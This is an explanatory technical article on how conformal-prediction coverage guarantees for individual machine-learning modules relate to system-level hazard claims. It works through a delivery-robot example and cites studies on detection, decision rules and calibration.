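# From prediction-set coverage of components to hazard claims about systems

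## What a coverage guarantee promises and what a hazard claim promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for expressing how uncertain a machine-learning model's answer is. It replaces the model's single answer with a prediction set, which is a set of possible answers sized to contain the true one at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 99%. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains, or covers, the true answer. The other cases are miscoverage. The method works with any model and any distribution of data, but a poor model produces larger sets. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s onward. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) is a textbook on the modern theory.

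Engineers now apply conformal prediction to neural networks inside robots and vehicles. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys this work and recommends the method because it is simple, assumes nothing about the learned model and runs fast enough for real-time use. But the people who must approve such a machine need a limit on how often the whole machine does something dangerous. The coverage of one component is evidence towards such a limit, but establishing the limit takes much more argument.

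The example here is a delivery robot on a city pavement. Three modules run in sequence, ten times a second. A pedestrian detector estimates where a nearby person stands, a trajectory predictor estimates where that person will be over the next few seconds, and a braking planner estimates the robot's stopping distance and brakes if its path and the person's could meet. A trip lasts 100 seconds, or 1,000 camera frames. The engineers have calibrated each module to 99% coverage with 999 labelled examples. The event to prevent is the robot driving into a person.

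### How split conformal prediction sets the threshold

The common variant is split conformal prediction. The engineers split their labelled data in two, train the detector on one part and keep the other as the calibration set. Here that set is n = 999 frames for which somebody has measured the person's true position. For each frame they compute a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's output. A natural score for the detector is the distance in metres between its estimate and the true position.

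They then sort the 999 scores from smallest to largest and pick one as the threshold. Writing α for the allowed miscoverage rate, the rule is

threshold = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 0.01 this comes to 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest of the 999 distances. Suppose that distance is 0.6 metres. On the street, the prediction set then holds every position that would score 0.6 or less, which is a disc of radius 0.6 metres around the detector's estimate.

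The proof that this works assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new case could come in any order without changing their joint distribution. Under exchangeability, a new frame's score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000 when pooled with the 999 old scores, leaving ties aside, however good or bad the detector is. The new score falls at or below the threshold exactly when it ranks among the lowest 990 of the 1,000, which has probability 990/1,000, or 99%. Sun (2022), in *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data*, gives the argument in a few lines. In general, if the threshold is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores and no two scores tie, the coverage is exactly k/(n + 1), as Angelopoulos and colleagues show.

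Coverage depends heavily on exchangeability. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease. Four met a 90% coverage target on test patients from the original dataset. On patients from a different population, where exchangeability did not hold, the coverage of all five fell to between 21% and 25%.

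The rule also sets a floor on α. If (n + 1)(1 − α) rounds up to a number larger than n, there is no score of that rank to pick. The threshold becomes infinite, and the prediction set contains every possible answer: the person might be anywhere. To avoid this, (n + 1)(1 − α) must be at most n, which rearranges to

α ≥ 1/(n + 1).

Lindemann and colleagues write the same condition as a minimum number of labelled examples, n ≥ (1 − α)/α. With 999 examples, the smallest useful α is 0.1%. An α of one in a million would require at least 999,999 examples, however accurate the detector is. Rates that small are common in safety work.

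### The average module and the module on the robot

The 99% is a marginal guarantee, which means that it is an average, and it averages over two things.

A coverage guarantee averages over inputs. If a tenth of all frames come from dusk, the detector could cover every daytime frame but only 90% of the dusk frames and still reach 99% overall. The higher daytime coverage does not protect a person crossing at dusk. Choosing a better score cannot remove this problem entirely. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for continuous inputs, any method that guarantees coverage at every input, whatever the distribution, must output sets of infinite expected size.

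The guarantee also averages over calibration sets. The engineers collected one batch of 999 frames and obtained one threshold, which the robot will use for months. A different batch would have given a slightly different threshold. The miscoverage rate of the deployed module is its realised miscoverage, which can be above or below 1%. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the marginal guarantee describes a user who recalibrates on fresh data before each round of predictions, and that hardly anyone works that way.

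How far the realised value strays follows from a known formula. If the examples are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the realised coverage of a module with threshold rank k has the distribution

realised coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

The Beta distributions are a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. They apply here because only the ranks of the scores matter, so we can treat the scores as uniform random numbers, and the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers has a Beta distribution. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) stress in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* that in practice one deployment is one draw from this Beta distribution, and the marginal guarantee fixes only that distribution's mean.

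For the robot's detector, the formula gives Beta(990, 10). The realised miscoverage averages 1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. One calibration in twenty produces a detector that misses more than about 1.6% of frames. About 46% of calibrations produce one that misses more than 1%, so an engineer who tells an assessor that "this detector misses at most 1% of frames" is wrong nearly half the time, even when every assumption holds.

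Smaller calibration sets do much worse. Kladny and colleagues calibrated a classifier of tissue images many times, with a target of 90% coverage. With 10 examples per calibration, 19% of the calibrated classifiers covered less than 85% of cases, close to the 20% that the Beta formula predicts. The shortfall disappeared at 200 examples. Sets as small as 10 are plausible because calibration data thin out quickly when engineers want a separate figure for each operating condition. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in aeronautics, where a designer may want an error figure for each region of an aircraft. It proposes a guarantee for the single predictor the user has.

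Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained failure predictors, networks that watch a robot's camera images and raise an alarm before the robot fails. They compared conformal prediction with PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory whose error bounds hold with a stated probability over the draw of the training data. They used a toy problem in which a failure occurs when the sum of an observed number and a hidden one exceeds a limit. The conformal method guaranteed an error rate of at most 5%, and the average over many training sets was below that. But error rates varied widely between individual predictors, and many exceeded 5%. A designer with a single training set cannot tell from the guarantee whether their predictor is one of these.

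PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this, but they add a margin to the measured error that shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. With 999 examples and 95% confidence, the formula in Farid and colleagues gives a margin of at least 6 percentage points, which is useless for a module that should miss 1% of the time. In their simulated drone experiment, which used 10,000 environments to compute the bound, the bound on the error was 12.8% and the actual error was 10.1%.

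Farid and colleagues also held that reducing the share of bad predictors is hard within conformal prediction. That is too pessimistic for the split variant with independent examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe running the same procedure at a stricter level and using the Beta distribution to work out how strict it must be. For the robot, the engineers would take the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th. Average miscoverage drops to 0.5%, and about 97% of calibrations give a detector that misses at most 1% of frames. However, the disc around each person gets larger and the robot brakes more often.

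The exact Beta calculation is worth doing here because the two simpler closed-form corrections that Lindemann and colleagues list both require a level above 100% with 999 examples, α = 0.01 and 95% confidence, so neither yields a finite threshold. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) instead derives the size of the calibration set from the confidence the user wants. If the robot's engineers kept the nominal rate at 1% and wanted the 95% upper limit at 1.1%, they would need about 28,000 examples.

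The Beta formula requires a stronger assumption than the marginal guarantee does. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive it for independent examples and warn that exchangeability alone is not enough. Frames a tenth of a second apart look nearly identical, so 999 frames from one trip would carry far less information than 999 independent frames. The figures above therefore assume that each calibration frame comes from a different trip.

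### What a hazard claim contains

Safety engineers start with the whole system. In the functional safety assessment that the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes, the team first identifies the system's hazards, then judges how likely and how severe each one is, and only then writes requirements for the software and hardware. A hazard is a system state or event that can lead to harm, such as the robot driving into a person. The hazard rate is the expected number of hazards per hour, per trip or per task. A demand is a situation in which the hazard will occur unless the system responds correctly, such as someone stepping off a doorstep into the robot's path. Most frames contain no demand, so most of the successes behind a detector's 99% can come from frames where a miss would have hurt nobody.

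A hazard claim for the robot might be that, with 95% confidence, it drives into a person on at most one trip in 100,000. The numbers are illustrative, but the form is typical, and every part of it differs from the coverage guarantee.

| | Coverage guarantee for the detector | Hazard claim for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One frame | One trip of 1,000 frames, with all three modules and the brakes |
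| Population | New frames exchangeable with the 999 calibration frames | Trips in the streets, weather and hours in which the robot will operate |
| Event | The person's true position lies outside the set | The robot drives into a person |
| Rate | At most 1%, on average | At most 1 in 100,000 |
| Confidence | None for the module in use, unless the engineers add it | 95%, for the robot in use |

Neither the coverage guarantee nor the hazard claim implies the other. At a 1% miss rate per frame, the detector should miss on about ten frames per trip. These misses do not cause ten collisions, because many of them place the person closer than they are or last only one frame before the next image corrects them. Even with perfect coverage, the robot can hit someone if the planner does not use the prediction set or the brakes fail.

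The population row may be the hardest to defend. The National Academies ask for calibration data that match deployment as closely as possible, but accept that calibration always assumes a deployment distribution. They conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. A marginal guarantee has this weakness because poor coverage in a rare condition barely changes the average.

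To get from the left column to the right one, the argument needs these steps:

1. State the hazard as an event that a recording of the trip could settle, and check that the planner acts safely whenever the sets cover the truth.
2. Choose scores and labels so that a miss has something to do with danger. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) treats every miscoverage as a potential safety failure, and its guarantee comes to 44% where the robots succeeded about 95% of the time.
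3. Convert a rate per frame into a rate per trip or per hour. This takes an estimate of how often demands occur.
4. Combine the modules and the time steps. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proves, for its class of models, that a miss at system level forces a miss in at least one subsystem, so that the union bound (the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances) can limit the total.
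5. Account for errors that arrive together, as when low sun blinds the detector for forty frames in a row.
6. Keep exchangeability intact once the robot is driving, in spite of closed-loop shift, the change in a module's inputs that the robot's own actions cause.
7. Add the failures that no prediction set describes, such as worn brakes, with a fault tree or a model of the whole loop.
8. Replace averages with limits for the deployed modules. If each of the three limits holds with 95% confidence, all three together are sure to hold only with 85%.

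A shorter route is to treat each whole trip as one example and calibrate the system on its collisions or near misses. One way to do this is conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that bounds the expected value of a chosen loss. Calibrating on whole trips makes several of these steps unnecessary, but the same kind of floor applies as before, with trips in place of frames. A limit of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 recorded trips, or nearly 2,800 hours of driving.

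## Stating the hazard as an event and checking how the planner uses the sets

"The robot drives into a person" is too vague to have a probability. Two people watching the same recording could disagree about whether it covers a brushed coat, or a child who runs into the robot after it has stopped. The engineers might define the hazard as the event H that, at some moment in the trip, part of the robot touches a person while the robot is moving. H includes the brushed coat but excludes the child. It also excludes a cyclist who rides into the robot after it stops suddenly, which matters below.

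### The containment argument

Let M be the event that some prediction set misses the truth during the trip. Let A be the event that some other assumption fails, for instance because the brakes are worn. Suppose the engineers can prove that H never happens unless M or A happens. Then every trip with a collision is also a trip with a miss or a failed assumption, and the union bound gives

P(H) ≤ P(M) + P(A).

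M spans three modules and 1,000 frames, so its probability can be much higher than the 1% for one module on one frame.

The proof that H lies inside M and A involves no probability. In a simple case, the robot drives at 1.5 metres a second straight towards someone standing still. It needs less than 1.2 metres to stop, and it covers 0.15 metres between frames. If the nearest point of the detector's disc is at least 1.35 metres away, the planner keeps the robot driving for one more frame. Otherwise it brakes.

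Suppose the person is at least 1.2 metres away when a frame begins. If the robot brakes, it stops in time. If it drives on and the disc covers the person, then the person is at least 1.35 metres away, and will still be at least 1.2 metres away when the next frame begins. The same reasoning applies to every later frame, so the robot never reaches the person.

Anyone can check these steps without data. The engineers need statistics only afterwards, to estimate how often the premises fail. One premise is coverage. The others, which belong in A, are the 1.2-metre stopping distance, the time between frames, and a clear space around the robot when the trip starts. A person whom the detector does not report has no disc, so the containment holds only if the engineers count that frame as a miss or list the case under A.

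The proof requires only that the person is no nearer than the disc's nearest point, so a miss is harmless when the person is farther away than predicted.

### Perception contracts

Control engineers make a similar argument using perception contracts, which specify, for each true state of the world, the range of outputs that a learned perception module may give. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses these contracts to work out when an aircraft can land safely and when a drone can fly safely through a row of gates. The method can also find conditions that may make flight unsafe, such as a low sun.

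A contract has to meet two conditions, conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the module's outputs stay within the specified range, and a coverage guarantee can give a probability for this. Correctness is the deterministic condition that, while the outputs stay in that range, the controller keeps the system inside a set of safe states that it never has to leave. For the robot, these are the states in which the person is at least 1.2 metres away.

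A vehicle on the road knows the module's output but not the true state, so it needs the contract in reverse, from the output to the possible true states. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns a map from each perceived value to an error bound, and the controller compensates for that bound. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, compute the set of states that could have produced the output, and the controller acts as if the riskiest of them were the true state. They prove that the system stays safe if the set contains the true state and the risk ranking is sound, meaning that any control action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

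They tested this on a simulated car following another car, in 54 scenarios that combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 ended safely, which supports the deterministic half without proving it. With learned perception, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction prevented 33 of these failures and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state had fallen outside the set, according to the logs, so these failures were all in M.

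The sets came from a neural network without a coverage guarantee and contained the truth in 91.2% of test data, yet 22% of the scenarios failed. Miao and colleagues also tuned their risk ranking by trial and error, so its soundness is another assumption for A.

### Four ways to use a set

Suppose the robot's trajectory predictor distinguishes three things a person might do in the next few seconds: stand still, walk along the pavement, or cross the robot's path. For one person it gives walking 90%, crossing 8% and standing 2%, and the prediction set is {walking, crossing}.

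The planner can look for a speed and a path that avoid the person in both cases in the set. If it finds them, it won't hit the person as long as the set contains the true case. Model-predictive controllers, which replan a short stretch of path at every step, can use conformal regions in this way.

The planner can also use the max-min rule, which rates each action by its worst outcome over the set and picks the action whose worst outcome is best. This rule always returns an action, even when every available action would hit the person in one of the two cases. The containment therefore holds only if the engineers also check that the chosen action's worst outcome is not a collision.

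Some planners act only on sets with a single member, and otherwise slow down or ask a human. If slowing down is safe, this preserves the containment, because a wrong action requires a miss. But the error rate among the cases where the planner acts can be well above α. For a choice between two labels, *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives that rate as

error rate of single-member sets = (α − share of empty sets) / (share of single-member sets).

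A set with both labels cannot miss, so all the misses fall on the other sets. If α is 1%, no set is empty and a fifth of the sets have one member, then 5% of the single-member sets are wrong. The planner still takes a wrong action in only 1% of all cases. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method that produces single-member sets more often at the same coverage, so such a planner can act more often.

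If the planner acts only on the most probable member of the set, a collision can happen even when the set contains the truth. For example, the robot drives on because walking has a probability of 90%, and hits the person when they cross, although crossing was also in the set. A planner that uses only the centre of the detector's disc has the same flaw. An assessor has to check the planner's code for this flaw, because the calibration records will not show it.

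### Passing sets through program code

A planner's code usually combines several inputs and branches on them. Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, define what such code should output when its neural components return sets. The output is the set of all results from running the code on every combination of set members.

In their example, a program counts the amounts above 5 in a handwritten ledger. The prediction sets for four digits are {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}, and the program runs on every combination of digits from these sets. The count is 2 if the second digit is 0 and 3 if it is 8, whatever the third digit is, so the output is the set {2, 3}. If each prediction set contains the true digit, then one of the runs used the true combination, and the output set contains the true count. This holds for any code, including code with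 if-statements.

Barnaby and colleagues use these output sets to learn programs from a user's examples, so that one misread digit does not rule out the right program. Their tool found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, while earlier techniques found it in at most 65%. A safety proof can use the same rule, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five images with four possible labels each require 4⁵ = 1,024 runs.

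One of their remedies is to compute with intervals, so that {0, 8} becomes everything from 0 to 8. The result may include extra outputs but omits none, so containment still holds. They also sample a few members at a time, but only to rank the questions they might ask the user. A planner that sampled could miss the true combination, so its output set would no longer be guaranteed to contain the true output.

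The robot's detector passes its position estimate to the trajectory predictor. If the engineers calibrated the predictor on hand-measured positions, its 99% coverage does not apply when the detector's estimate is half a metre off. They must either run the predictor over the whole disc, using something like the interval method, or recalibrate it on the detector's own outputs.

### What justifies the max-min rule

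Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, asked what kind of decision-maker prediction sets are suited to. Their answer is one who cares about value at risk, the highest level of utility that an action reaches with probability at least 1 − α. Write X for the input, Y for the truth and u for the utility. The decision-maker wants a policy a and a guaranteed floor ν that satisfy

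P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

with the floor as high as possible on average.

The max-min rule gives such a floor almost by definition, because if the truth is in the set, the utility is at least the minimum over the set. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) notes that any set with coverage is enough for this.

Kiyani and colleagues prove two stronger results. If the decision-maker knows only the set, and α is below 0.5, no other rule has a better worst case over all data distributions consistent with the coverage guarantee. Even someone who knew the true distribution would lose nothing by using a set designed for the decision, which contains every outcome under which the chosen action reaches its floor. Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, estimates these sets from any model's probabilities and tunes one number on calibration data so that coverage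 holds.

The design has a drawback for hazard claims. To raise the average floor, it gives more coverage to inputs where coverage reduces utility only a little and less to inputs where it reduces utility a lot. The inputs that get less coverage may be the ambiguous ones, such as a scene with a person who might be about to cross. Kiyani and colleagues note that their theory extends to separate guarantees for groups of inputs chosen in advance, which would limit this problem.

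They tested the algorithm on chest X-rays with four diagnoses and four responses. Taking no action has a utility of 10 for a healthy patient, 0 for one with Covid-19 or pneumonia, and 1 for one with lung opacity. Additional testing has a utility of at least 4 for every diagnosis. So, leaving empty sets aside, the max-min rule chooses no action only when the set is {normal}, and it chooses no action for a Covid-19 patient only if the set omits Covid-19. This is a complete proof of containment, which a reader can check against the table of 16 utilities.

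At α = 2%, Risk-Averse Calibration took no action for fewer than 10% of the Covid-19 patients, and average utility fell by less than 5%. A policy that maximised expected utility using the model's calibrated probabilities took no action for over 60% of them. The share of Covid-19 patients missed can exceed 2% because the 2% limit applies to the average over all patients. If one patient in five had Covid-19, missing 10% of them would amount to 2% of all patients.

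### Losses outside the set, and guarantees for each action

Value at risk ignores how bad things get in the remaining α of cases. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, minimise expected loss instead. They show that the worst expected loss of an action, over all distributions that fit the coverage, is

L_in + α · max(0, L_out − L_in),

where L_in and L_out are the action's worst losses inside and outside the set. In the worst case, the most damaging outcome inside the set has probability 1 − α and the most damaging one outside has probability α.

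Suppose the robot's prediction set shows nobody in the path, a needless stop counts as a loss of 1, and a collision counts as a loss of K. By the formula, the worst-case expected loss is αK for driving on and 1 for stopping. With α = 1%, the robot should drive on only if a collision is less than 100 times as bad as a needless stop. Hardly anyone would accept that a collision is so mild, so the robot would never move. To justify moving, the engineers need a much smaller α or evidence that most misses are harmless.

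The derivation assumes that coverage holds at every input, which is stronger than the marginal guarantee. Wang and Dobriban apply the rule to marginal sets anyway and rely on experiments. On the X-ray task with the original utilities, their method made fewer critical mistakes than Risk-Averse Calibration but had a slightly higher average loss. When they multiplied the penalty for severe mistakes by ten, the average loss of Risk-Averse Calibration rose sharply at larger α, while their method almost eliminated critical mistakes. They also ran a toy driving test on road images, with a loss of 60 for a collision and 6 for a needless stop. With ordinary conformal sets, their rule beat max-min once α reached 3%. The test treated each image as a single decision and did not model stopping distance or later frames.

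Coverage also averages over actions. If the robot steers onto the road to overtake people in 0.5% of frames, a 99% guarantee allows the sets to miss in every one of those frames. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) require coverage of 1 − α for each action, among the cases in which the planner takes it. The thresholds are hard to calibrate because they determine the sets, the sets determine the actions, and the actions determine which cases count towards which threshold. Zhu and colleagues fit all the thresholds together, one per action, and prove the guarantee for exchangeable data and a finite list of actions.

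On the X-ray task at α = 5%, the new method's rate of critical errors was 0.35%, against 3.99% for Risk-Averse Calibration. The new method sent 91% of patients for additional testing, compared with 68% under Risk-Averse Calibration, and this probably explains much of the improvement. It also suggests more caution than Zhu and colleagues do when they argue that the method is not excessively cautious because the average set grew only from 3.25 to 3.37 labels out of four. In a test that focused on one less common action, coverage for that action was 92.7% with the new method and 87.1% with Risk-Averse Calibration, both below the 95% target. The new method may have fallen short because the theorem applies to the exact best thresholds, which the experiments approximated iteratively.

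The containment bound is based on misses over all cases together, so it does not need a guarantee for each action. Such guarantees become useful when the mix of actions changes. If the robot moves to a district with narrow pavements and overtakes on the road ten times as often, the old average no longer applies, but a separate figure for overtaking might still apply.

### Empty sets, oversized sets and fallbacks

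A prediction set over labels is empty when every label scores above the threshold. A planner that checks whether any label in the set leads to a collision will then find none and keep driving. Mathematical conventions for empty sets differ. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) studies outcomes that depend on the action taken, so each action has its own set, and it assigns an empty set the highest possible utility. This is harmless in a proof, but a planner that used this convention would favour any action whose set was empty. Wang and Dobriban suggest assigning an infinite loss, which is much safer for a robot.

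An empty set is always a miss, so P(M) already includes it, but the robot can detect it. If 1% of sets miss, including 0.4% that are empty, and the robot responds safely to every empty set, only the remaining 0.6% can lead to a collision.

Sets can also be too large to plan around. A disc 1.2 metres across on a pavement two metres wide leaves a gap of at most 0.8 metres, and a robot wider than that has no path that avoids every position in the set. In the X-ray task, the sets from Risk-Averse Calibration contained an average of 3.25 of the four labels at α = 5% and 3.77 at α = 1%. The system could still act because additional testing is a tolerable response to every diagnosis. The robot needs a response that is tolerable wherever the person is, and stopping is the obvious candidate.

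The containment proof then assumes that stopping is safe, which is not always true. A cyclist close behind may ride into a robot that brakes hard. H, as worded above, does not count this collision because the robot is no longer moving, so the proof holds even if the cyclist is hurt. Suppose the robot makes a needless hard stop on 2% of trips, and one such stop in 1,000 ends with someone being injured by hitting it from behind. That is 2 injuries in 100,000 trips, twice the limit in the robot's hazard claim, even if no set ever misses. A stricter α makes this worse, because larger sets cause more stops.

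The experiments above mostly leave this risk out. Miao and colleagues rule out "always brake", but they measure the downside of their correction mainly by how long a drive takes. Wang and Dobriban penalize stopping but assume it can't lead to a collision. The robot's engineers would have to widen H to include collisions from behind and treat stopping as an action with its own worst case. To do this, they would need a prediction set for whoever is following the robot.

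## Choosing scores and labels that track the hazard

In the containment proof for the delivery robot, a frame is a miss if the disc leaves the person out or if the detector reports nobody. The calibration may use a different definition of a miss, depending on the nonconformity score, which cases the engineers score, and what the annotators recorded as the truth. With the wrong choices, a coverage guarantee can be correct and still have little to do with collisions.

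### Missed signals in the railway studies

On France's secondary railway lines, train drivers have to read light signals beside the track. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) ran a pretrained detector, which draws a box around each signal it finds, on 1,395 images from the driver's viewpoint. Only 10.6% of the detected signals lay entirely inside their boxes. They then used 700 of the images to calibrate a margin for each side of the box, aiming for 90% coverage. With these margins, the share of signals entirely inside their boxes rose to 92.1%.

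Both figures leave out the signals that the detector missed. To compute a score, the researchers paired each true signal with a predicted box that overlapped it. A signal without such a box had no score, so it affected neither the margins nor the test result. The share of all signals that the boxes cover is

P(covered) = P(covered | detected) × P(detected).

If a detector found only half of the signals, 92.1% coverage of those it found would be 46% coverage of all signals. Andéol and colleagues warn that the result is only as good as the underlying detector.

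Their next study, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), compared this per-box guarantee with a per-image one. The per-image version uses conformal risk control to limit the average share of an image's signals that the enlarged boxes fail to cover. A missed signal now counts as uncovered. The table shows how many times wider and taller the boxes had to become, on average, to meet a 90% target per box or a 10% loss limit per image. Average precision is a standard accuracy score with a maximum of 1.

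| Detector | Average precision | Enlargement, per box | Enlargement, per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, pretrained | 0.23 | 1.35 | No margin is enough |
| DETR, pretrained | 0.29 | 1.81 | No margin is enough |
| DiffusionDet, pretrained | 0.45 | 1.53 | 3.22 |
| YOLOv5m, fine-tuned | 0.36 | 1.33 | 13.06 |
| DETR, fine-tuned | 0.42 | 1.61 | 3.36 |

The fine-tuned YOLOv5m looks best per box because it reported few signals and located those accurately. Per image, it is the worst of the three detectors that could meet the limit, because the margin has to grow until the box around one signal happens to cover another that the detector missed. Two detectors failed at every margin because there is no box to enlarge in an image where the detector reports nothing.

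### Crowds, empty frames and false alarms

A per-image average still tracks the robot's hazard poorly. In a crowd of 20, failing to cover the person nearest the robot adds only 5% to that image's loss. If every frame showed such a crowd, a 1% limit would allow the detector to leave the nearest person uncovered in a fifth of them. Empty images also lower the average because their loss is zero. If only one frame in twenty contains a person, a 1% limit allows an average loss of 20% in the frames that do.

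The engineers can avoid both problems by setting the loss to 1 whenever the sets leave out anyone within, say, five metres, and calibrating only on frames with somebody in that range. Conformal risk control applies here because the loss never rises as the sets grow.

Enlarging the prediction sets does not help when the detector reports nobody. Detectors give each candidate box a confidence score and discard boxes below a threshold, which the second railway study fixed at 0.3. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) calibrates this threshold first and the margins afterwards. Its losses for the threshold compare only the number of boxes with the number of true objects, so a box around a lamp post can offset a missed person at this stage.

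The margin step then pairs each true object with its nearest predicted box and enlarges the boxes until they cover enough of the objects. The result depends heavily on what "nearest" means. When Andéol and colleagues measured distance by how far a box had to grow to contain the object, the best setting enlarged the boxes by 6%. With a common overlap measure, the boxes became 29 times as large at the same overall error level.

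Lowering the threshold also lets in false alarms, which this method does not limit. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) calibrated a separate threshold for each weather condition, allowing a detector to miss 20% of objects on average. The detector then produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image in fog, rain, snow and sand, and between 43 and 117 at night. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, it missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. A robot that braked for every detection would hardly move after dark, and a 20% miss rate would still be far too high for its hazard claim.

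Taylor and colleagues propose that the user choose λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. The system keeps a box if its calibrated probability of being a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 99, it keeps every box with a probability of 1% or more. This rule makes the trade-off explicit, but it does not yet come with a guarantee on misses. It also applies the same λ to a distant parked car as to a child in front of the robot.

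### Overlap, distance and direction

Benchmarks usually score a predicted box by intersection over union, the area it shares with the true box divided by the area the two cover together. A box can score well and still cut off part of the object. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) studies a landing system that crops the image to the detected runway, finds the runway's corners in the crop and works out the aircraft's position from them. If the crop cuts off corners, the position estimate becomes unreliable.

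They therefore counted a detection as correct only if it overlapped the runway sufficiently and contained all of it. On the usual accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 100, one detector reached 96.88. When detections also had to contain the whole runway, as the next module needs, its score was 0.77. Adding calibrated margins that averaged about nine pixels per side raised this to 56.86, with a coverage target of only 70%. Unlike the per-box coverage figure, the stricter score also falls when the detector misses a runway. Every image in the dataset contained exactly one runway, so the study could not test scenes with several objects.

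The robot's planner instead uses the distance to the nearest part of the person, so the share of the person that a region covers can be misleading. Suppose that, seen from above, a person takes up 0.3 square metres, including a leg 0.1 metres wide that extends 0.3 metres towards the robot. A region that leaves out only the leg covers 90% of the person but places them 0.3 metres too far away, a distance the robot travels in two frames. A region that leaves out 10% on the far side does no harm, because the distance to the nearest part stays the same.

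A better score for this planner is

score = estimated distance − true distance,

with both distances measured from the robot to the nearest part of the person. The score is positive when the person is closer than the detector reports and negative when they are farther away. If the 990th smallest score is q, the planner subtracts q from each estimated distance before deciding whether to brake. Errors that place the person too close never increase q. If both scores refer to the same point on the person, q is also never larger than the radius of the disc, because two positions that lie 0.6 metres apart cannot differ by more than 0.6 metres in their distance from the robot.

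The direction of a detector's errors can matter more than their number. Suppose two detectors are tested on 10,000 frames that each show one person. In 200 of the frames, the person is so close that the robot must brake.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses that place a close person too far away | 2 | 40 |
| Misses that place a close person too near | 38 | 0 |
| Misses on distant people | 60 | 60 |
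| Coverage over all frames | 99% | 99% |
| Coverage of close people | 80% | 80% |
| Frames in which the planner drives on, out of those where it must brake | 1% | 20% |

If the planner drives on after every miss that places a close person too far away, detector B is 20 times as likely as detector A to cause that failure when a person is close. Neither overall coverage nor coverage of close people shows this difference.

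The score's units also matter. Suppose the camera shows a person as 850 pixels tall at 2 metres and 85 pixels tall at 20 metres, and the detector infers distance from height. An error of 8.5 pixels then shifts the near person by about 2 centimetres and the distant person by about 2 metres. A score in pixels treats these errors as equal. A score in metres distinguishes them, but if most calibration frames show distant people, their errors set the threshold, and the robot brakes for people who are far away. Margins proportional to the size of the box do not always work either. According to Andéol and colleagues, an earlier study of pedestrian detection from vehicles preferred fixed margins because proportional ones became too large for people close to the camera.

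A planner-aware score measures each error by its effect on the planner's decision, which avoids having to choose units. For the robot, an error counts only if it makes the planner drive on when it should brake.

### Calibrating on failures alone

Such a score creates a new problem because the robot must brake in very few frames. If it must brake in 1% of frames, an alarm that never sounds reaches 99% coverage while missing every failure.

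Class-conditional calibration solves this by using only examples from the class that matters. Suppose a classifier gives each camera image a probability p that the system is about to fail. The engineers collect n images that really do precede a failure and compute the score 1 − p for each. They set the threshold q from these scores by the same rule as before, and the alarm sounds whenever p ≥ 1 − q. By the usual ranking argument, applied to failures only,

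P(alarm | failure) ≥ 1 − α.

The bound holds no matter how rare failures are. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) point out in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* that this probability is the alarm's recall, the share of failures it catches. The Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm fits a single deployed alarm better. It also picks a threshold from the ordered scores of one class, but it keeps the error on that class below the limit with high probability instead of on average (*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, 2026).

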